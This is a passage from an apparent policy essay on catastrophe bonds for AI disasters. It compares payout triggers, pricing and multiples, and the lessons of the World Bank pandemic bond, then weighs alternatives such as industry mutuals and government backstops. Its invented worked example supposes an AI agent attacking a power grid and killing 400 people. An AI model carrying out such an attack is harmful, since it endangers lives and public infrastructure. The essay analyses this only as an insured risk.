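|---|---|---|
| Simple: the parties can foresee when it pays | Easy to describe, but the outcome of a trial is hard to predict | Varies from bond to bond |
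| Transparent: all parties have the same data and calculations | The ruling is public, but the developer holds much of the technical evidence | The terms are public, but investors rely on auditors' ratings |
| Objective: it uses reliable and consistent measurements | Possible for the technical test, but liability requires judgement | Possible, but a developer may choose a measure that requires judgement |
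| Verifiable: outsiders can confirm the result | Yes for the ruling, but difficult for the technical test | Depends on access to evidence after the incident |
| Pre-agreed: the rules exist before the event | Yes, if the contract defines the technical failure and names the court | Yes |

The escrow design is the stronger of the two on verification because a court can compel evidence and hear both sides, but victims wait longer to be paid. The AI risk bond could satisfy all five criteria if a developer chose a clear public measure. But the criteria would not stop the developer from setting the threshold so high that the bond never paid. Even a simple, objective trigger can cover the wrong events, so a designer must also ask which disasters it would leave out.

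### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent attacks one country's power grid in winter and cuts off 5 gigawatts of supply for 200 hours, a little over eight days. The outage kills 400 people. Customers go without 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity, a loss of $10 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Investigators establish on day 60 that an AI agent ran the attack.

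Suppose that a bond adapts the PEF's main conditions to this risk.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 deaths | 400 deaths | Yes |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | All deaths in one country | No |
| 12 weeks since the start | Power returned more than ten weeks before this date | Yes |
| Confirmed cause | Investigators confirm the cause on day 60 | Yes |
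| Harm still growing after 12 weeks | No new outages since the second week | No |

The bond pays nothing. Removing the rule about a second country would not help, because this kind of attack does most of its damage at once and is no longer growing 12 weeks later.

A $400 million bond with an early tier would work better. The early tier pays $80 million when a single cyberattack has deprived customers of 50,000 megawatt-hours, whether or not an AI ran it. The main tier pays the other $320 million if the total reaches 500,000 megawatt-hours and the calculation agent finds that an AI system ran the attack. The example outage passes the lower threshold after 10 hours and the higher one after 100. The $80 million can go out within days, once the agent has checked the operator's figures and confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage. The $320 million follows soon after day 60.

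Suppose that the main tier has a 2% chance of paying in any year. The early tier has a 5% chance, because it also covers smaller attacks and attacks without AI. The expected loss each year is then:

- Without the early tier: $400 million × 2% = $8 million, or 2.0% of the collateral
- With the early tier: ($80 million × 5%) + ($320 million × 2%) = $10.4 million, or 2.6% of the collateral

Paying out faster costs $2.4 million a year, before any extra return that investors demand for bearing the risk. This cost comes entirely from the 3% chance each year that an event triggers the early tier but not the main one. Some of those payouts would meet real emergencies, and others would be false positives. Raising the threshold so that the early tier had only a 3% chance of paying each year would cut the extra cost to $800,000 a year, but the bond would then pay nothing in some of the smaller emergencies.

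## Choosing the price, the size and the kind of cover

A catastrophe bond costs more than its expected loss, so its designer has to ask whether the cover is worth the extra charge and whether the people paying could get the same protection for less elsewhere.

### Whether the PEF was good value

According to the World Bank, donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance window paid out $195.84 million, or $1.83 for every dollar of premium. But when the donors bought the cover in 2017, its value depended on what it would pay on average. If the swaps were as risky as the bonds, the modelled expected loss was $9.8 million a year on Class A and $11.6 million a year on Class B, or about $64 million in total over three years. On that assumption, the donors paid about $1.67 for each dollar of expected payout.

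The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* compares the payout to a lottery win, since winning doesn't mean the ticket was a good bet. If the virus had emerged in August 2020, a month after the bonds matured, the donors would have paid the same premiums and received nothing. The model's estimate was that Class B had about a one-in-four chance of paying within three years, so the payout doesn't show that the model underestimated the risk. The donors would break even on average only if the true risk was two-thirds higher than that estimate.

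But the price was normal for the market. Investors compare bonds by their multiple, the annual risk premium divided by the expected loss. The multiple was about 1.9 for Class A and 1.5 for Class B. Moody's puts the average for catastrophe bonds issued in 2017 at 1.86, the lowest on record.

*Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (Clarke, 2020) explains why the payout looked small beside the premiums. Cover for a very rare event should pay out many times its premiums, but the scientists involved thought a pandemic was quite likely within the three years of cover. Even the full $425 million would have been only about four times the premiums, and the limit on coronavirus payouts cut that by more than half.

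### The price of an AI bond

AI Frontiers assumes that an AI catastrophe bond would have an expected loss of 2% a year. It then adds four to six times that amount, because investors charge more for risks that are new or hard to model:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral a year

AI Frontiers appears to count the expected loss twice. It bases its multiple on data from Artemis, but Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* divides the whole spread by the expected loss. The spread is everything investors earn above the return on the collateral, so it already includes the expected loss. With an expected loss of 2%, a multiple of four to six therefore gives a price of 8% to 12%. The table applies different multiples to a $500 million bond with the same expected loss.

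| Source of the multiple | Multiple | Price per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEF Class B | 1.5 | 3.0% | $15 million |
| PEF Class A | 1.9 | 3.9% | $19 million |
| Market average in 2023 | 4.54 | 9.1% | $45 million |
| AI Frontiers, without the double count | 4 to 6 | 8% to 12% | $40–60 million |
| AI Frontiers, as published | 5 to 7 | 10% to 14% | $50–70 million |

Artemis found that the 2023 average was the highest in more than 20 years, and that investors earn higher multiples on bonds with lower expected losses. An AI bond with an expected loss of 2% would therefore probably have a higher multiple than either class of PEF bond, even if investors understood the two risks equally well.

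The PEF multiples also come from 2017, an unusually cheap year. Prices have since come back down towards that level. *Catastrophe bond soft market not yet at 2017 levels* (Evans, 2026), published in September 2026, describes an analysis that found the market was not yet as depressed as in 2017. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) reports a further fall in October. Late 2026 would be a fairly good time for a developer to issue a bond.

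The double count matters less than the 2% itself, which is a guess. With the same multiples, an expected loss of 1% would give a price of 4% to 6%, and one of 4% would give 16% to 24%. The PEF's sponsors could at least draw on a model of a million simulated outbreaks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The insurers' prices might all be wrong, but the differences between them would give investors some idea of how uncertain the risk is.

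### Size and self-insurance

AI Frontiers assumes that five large developers would each pay $10 million a year. At 10% to 14%, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Removing the double count raises that range to about $420 million to $625 million. AI Frontiers calls its estimate a floor and says the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory.

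AI catastrophes could cost far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers one that does about $100 billion in direct damage and could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown. A $500 million bond would cover 0.5% of the direct damage, and a $5 billion market would cover 5%.

Ordinary insurers might be able to supply as much cover as the first bonds would. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on conversations with insurers. If governments required developers to carry catastrophe cover, a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of it for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but they would probably not go much beyond $500 million. AI bonds would therefore be most useful above that level, which the first ones would barely reach.

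The proposed cover could also be small compared with a leading developer's revenue. If a developer had revenue of $17 billion in a quarter, cover of $350 million to $500 million would equal two to three days' revenue, and the $10 million premium would equal about 80 minutes' revenue.

The Center for Global Development raised the same objection to the PEF. People insure their houses, which they couldn't afford to replace, but not their stationery. The World Bank was paying about $36 million a year for about $430 million of cover, although its disbursements had changed by more than the insured amount in all but one of the previous nine years. One rating agency thought the Bank could double its borrowing without harming its credit rating.

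A developer with high revenue may still lack the cash to pay claims. It can be making a loss, and a catastrophe that produced large claims would also reduce its sales and make it harder to raise money. Advocates of the AI risk bond accept that a fully collateralised bond is less efficient than an insurer that pools many unrelated risks, but they argue that rare AI disasters are difficult to pool anyway. Their case for the bond is that the collateral would still be available to pay victims if the developer or its insurer went bankrupt.

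But a developer could give victims the same security by putting $500 million of its own money in a trust. If its capital costs 12% a year and the trust earns 4%, the trust costs the developer $40 million a year, plus an expected loss of $10 million. The total, $50 million, is in the middle of the range for the bond, so the bond is not clearly cheaper.

The stronger argument for a bond is that outsiders examine the risk and stand to lose money. Trout expects that, unless the law forbids it, the largest developers will insure themselves through captives, insurers owned by the companies they cover. Captives would do little to correct overconfidence or the pressure to win market share, because their interests are so close to their owners'.

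### Linking the premium to safety

The PEF paid only for emergency response. Countries could not use its money to prepare, even if the outbreak was next door. AI bonds have two other aims, to compensate victims and to reward developers for safety, and late payment affects all three differently. Late money for emergency response lets an epidemic grow. Late compensation leaves victims in debt or without care, but interest can make up for part of the delay. The reward for safety depends mainly on what the developer pays before anything goes wrong, so the payout date hardly matters. A bond meant only for compensation and safety can therefore wait longer for an accurate finding of the cause than one that pays for repairs to a power grid.

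Unlike a virus, an AI developer can also lower the risk it creates. The Center for Global Development points out that premiums encourage prevention when those who pay them can reduce the expected damage. Under the PEF, donors paid the premiums while the recipient countries were responsible for preparedness. An AI developer would pay the premium and control much of the risk.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because investors bear part of the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates this moral hazard as low for catastrophe bonds, but the bonds it covers protect insurers against the failure of a model they don't control. The rating doesn't apply to a developer that sponsors a bond on its own models.

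AI Frontiers proposes countering the problem with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits. The index would also need evidence that a better score means a lower chance of catastrophe, which will be hard to find while catastrophes are so rare.

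*A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) describes a partial precedent, a $600 million North Carolina bond that encouraged measures to reduce damage before a disaster. It was the first of its kind and followed several failed attempts. Storms are a much easier case than AI, because engineers know much about how to make buildings withstand them.

Nuclear power, like AI, has had few accidents for insurers to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the US regulator's reports and with a separate industry safety index. This suggests that an insurer can usefully rate safety with little loss data, but American Nuclear Insurers relies on inspections, which bond investors would not carry out themselves.

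The surcharge also has to be large enough to influence developers. If one developer's share of the collateral is $100 million, cutting its price from 14% to 10% saves $4 million a year, or about half an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter. That saving is unlikely to persuade a company to delay a profitable model. With $5 billion of cover per developer, the same cut would save $200 million a year. AI Frontiers says that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so a saving of that size could affect their decisions.

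### What investors would be buying

AI Frontiers accepts that an AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their other holdings fell. Jonas, the former World Bank economist, objected to the PEF for the same reason in Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*, since a serious pandemic also pushes down markets.

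The problem could be worse for AI because so much of the stock market now depends on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. AI Frontiers suggests that investors who hold AI bonds could also bet against technology shares. But that bet loses money when the shares rise, and investors would want a higher return on the bond to make up for those losses. The same correlation makes the cover more valuable to the developer, which would receive the payout when its own share price had fallen and new capital was hard to find.

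Developers also know much more about the risk than investors do, because they have tested models that the public has never seen. The World Bank had no such private knowledge of the next virus. Outside testers could examine a developer's unreleased models for investors, but the developer might keep the most informative evidence confidential to avoid helping its rivals.

The risk of a three-year bond depends on models the developer has yet to build. Investors would see the testers' conclusion but not all the evidence for it. They might reasonably suspect that the developers most eager to sell bonds are those with the most worrying private results, and so charge every developer more. Safer developers could then decide the cover is not worth buying.

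Trout (2024) suggests a way to use private knowledge without publishing it in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. A government would survey many experts, including developers, about the chance of particular disasters, and pay more for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as respondents expect most others to answer honestly. A developer would still have a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting the developer's fee. Trout designed the survey for a government insurance scheme, but the results could also help price a bond.

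AI Frontiers argues that even a failed bond sale would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale could equally fail because the trigger was confusing or investors couldn't assess the evidence. For this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is sceptical of bonds as a source of information. Someone still has to measure the risk before investors can price it, so bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits.

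Cyber risk is the closest risk that investors already buy, so it gives an indication of demand. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to the same study. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, found that by September nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond that year in the main market for institutional investors. He attributes this to wider conditions in insurance and reinsurance, so it doesn't show that investors reject the risk.

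### The argument over renewing the PEF

Jonas argued that the World Bank should never have bought the insurance, because it sent money meant for the poorest countries to investors in rich ones. By her count, premiums, interest and fees came to $115 million, of which IDA paid $50 million, Japan $50 million and Germany $15 million. IDA was already making $27 billion of new loans a year, and she thought the Bank and the countries lacked preparation rather than money.

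The Center for Global Development also opposed renewal, but it defended parametric insurance for those who cannot bear a large loss themselves. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund could announce within hours that it would pay, because its trigger depended on the earthquake's magnitude. The Center wanted the Bank to put the money it saved by not renewing into schemes of that kind.

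Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, wanted the Bank to improve the PEF by giving it a simpler trigger and smaller, more frequent payouts. He also argued that insurance protects the money from politics. The United States had just suspended its contributions to WHO during the pandemic. Over the previous decade, the Bank's own Crisis Response Window had taken an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to make its first payment.

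GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* adds that new kinds of bond often start badly. Green bonds met similar criticism in 2007 and had grown into a market of almost $250 billion by 2019. The comparison is weak, because buyers of an ordinary green bond don't lose their money if a disaster happens.

Jonas and the Center are right that the Bank could afford the risk, and Clarke is right that having money doesn't guarantee its prompt release. But the Bank could have adopted a binding rule to release its own money when an outbreak met the same trigger. That would have given countries the same promise and saved about $43 million over three years, the difference between the premiums and the expected payout. A bond makes more sense when the sponsor can't make such a promise credibly, perhaps because it might be bankrupt when the payout is due.

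### Alternatives to a bond

An AI developer might well be bankrupt after a catastrophe. A bond is only one way to deal with that, and the table compares it with three others.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Effect on safety | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the collateral | Works through the premium, if the safety score is reliable | Expensive, and investors know less than the developer |
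| Industry mutual | Developers, through an insurer they own together | Members can set standards and check one another | Few members, and one shock could hurt them all |
| Shared liability | Other developers, once the responsible one runs out of money | Each developer benefits when its rivals are safer | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above a set amount | May weaken incentives unless fees reflect risk | Needs legislation and political support |

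*Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers a mutual promising both financially and for safety. US nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is central to how the industry polices itself. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) argues that an AI mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. All three work for a company that insures AI, and Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so much of the case for a mutual comes from one source.

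Trout doesn't expect a mutual to form without government pressure. He would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and forbid them to use captives. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

Developers could share liability without setting up an insurer. Lawfare describes a proposal to make leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company cannot pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that each developer would then have a reason to share safety tools with its rivals. But the other developers might have to pay just after the catastrophe had reduced the value of their own companies.

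Governments can cover losses that no private group could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Fee design matters here too. Trout notes that the government's charge to nuclear operators depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not reduce it.

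A bond could form one layer of such an arrangement. In the invented blackout that caused $10 billion of damage, the $400 million bond would cover 4% of the loss, and a mutual with a $2 billion limit would cover another 20%. Other developers, the government or the victims would bear the remaining $7.6 billion. The bond's early tier could pay while the mutual and the courts worked out who was responsible.
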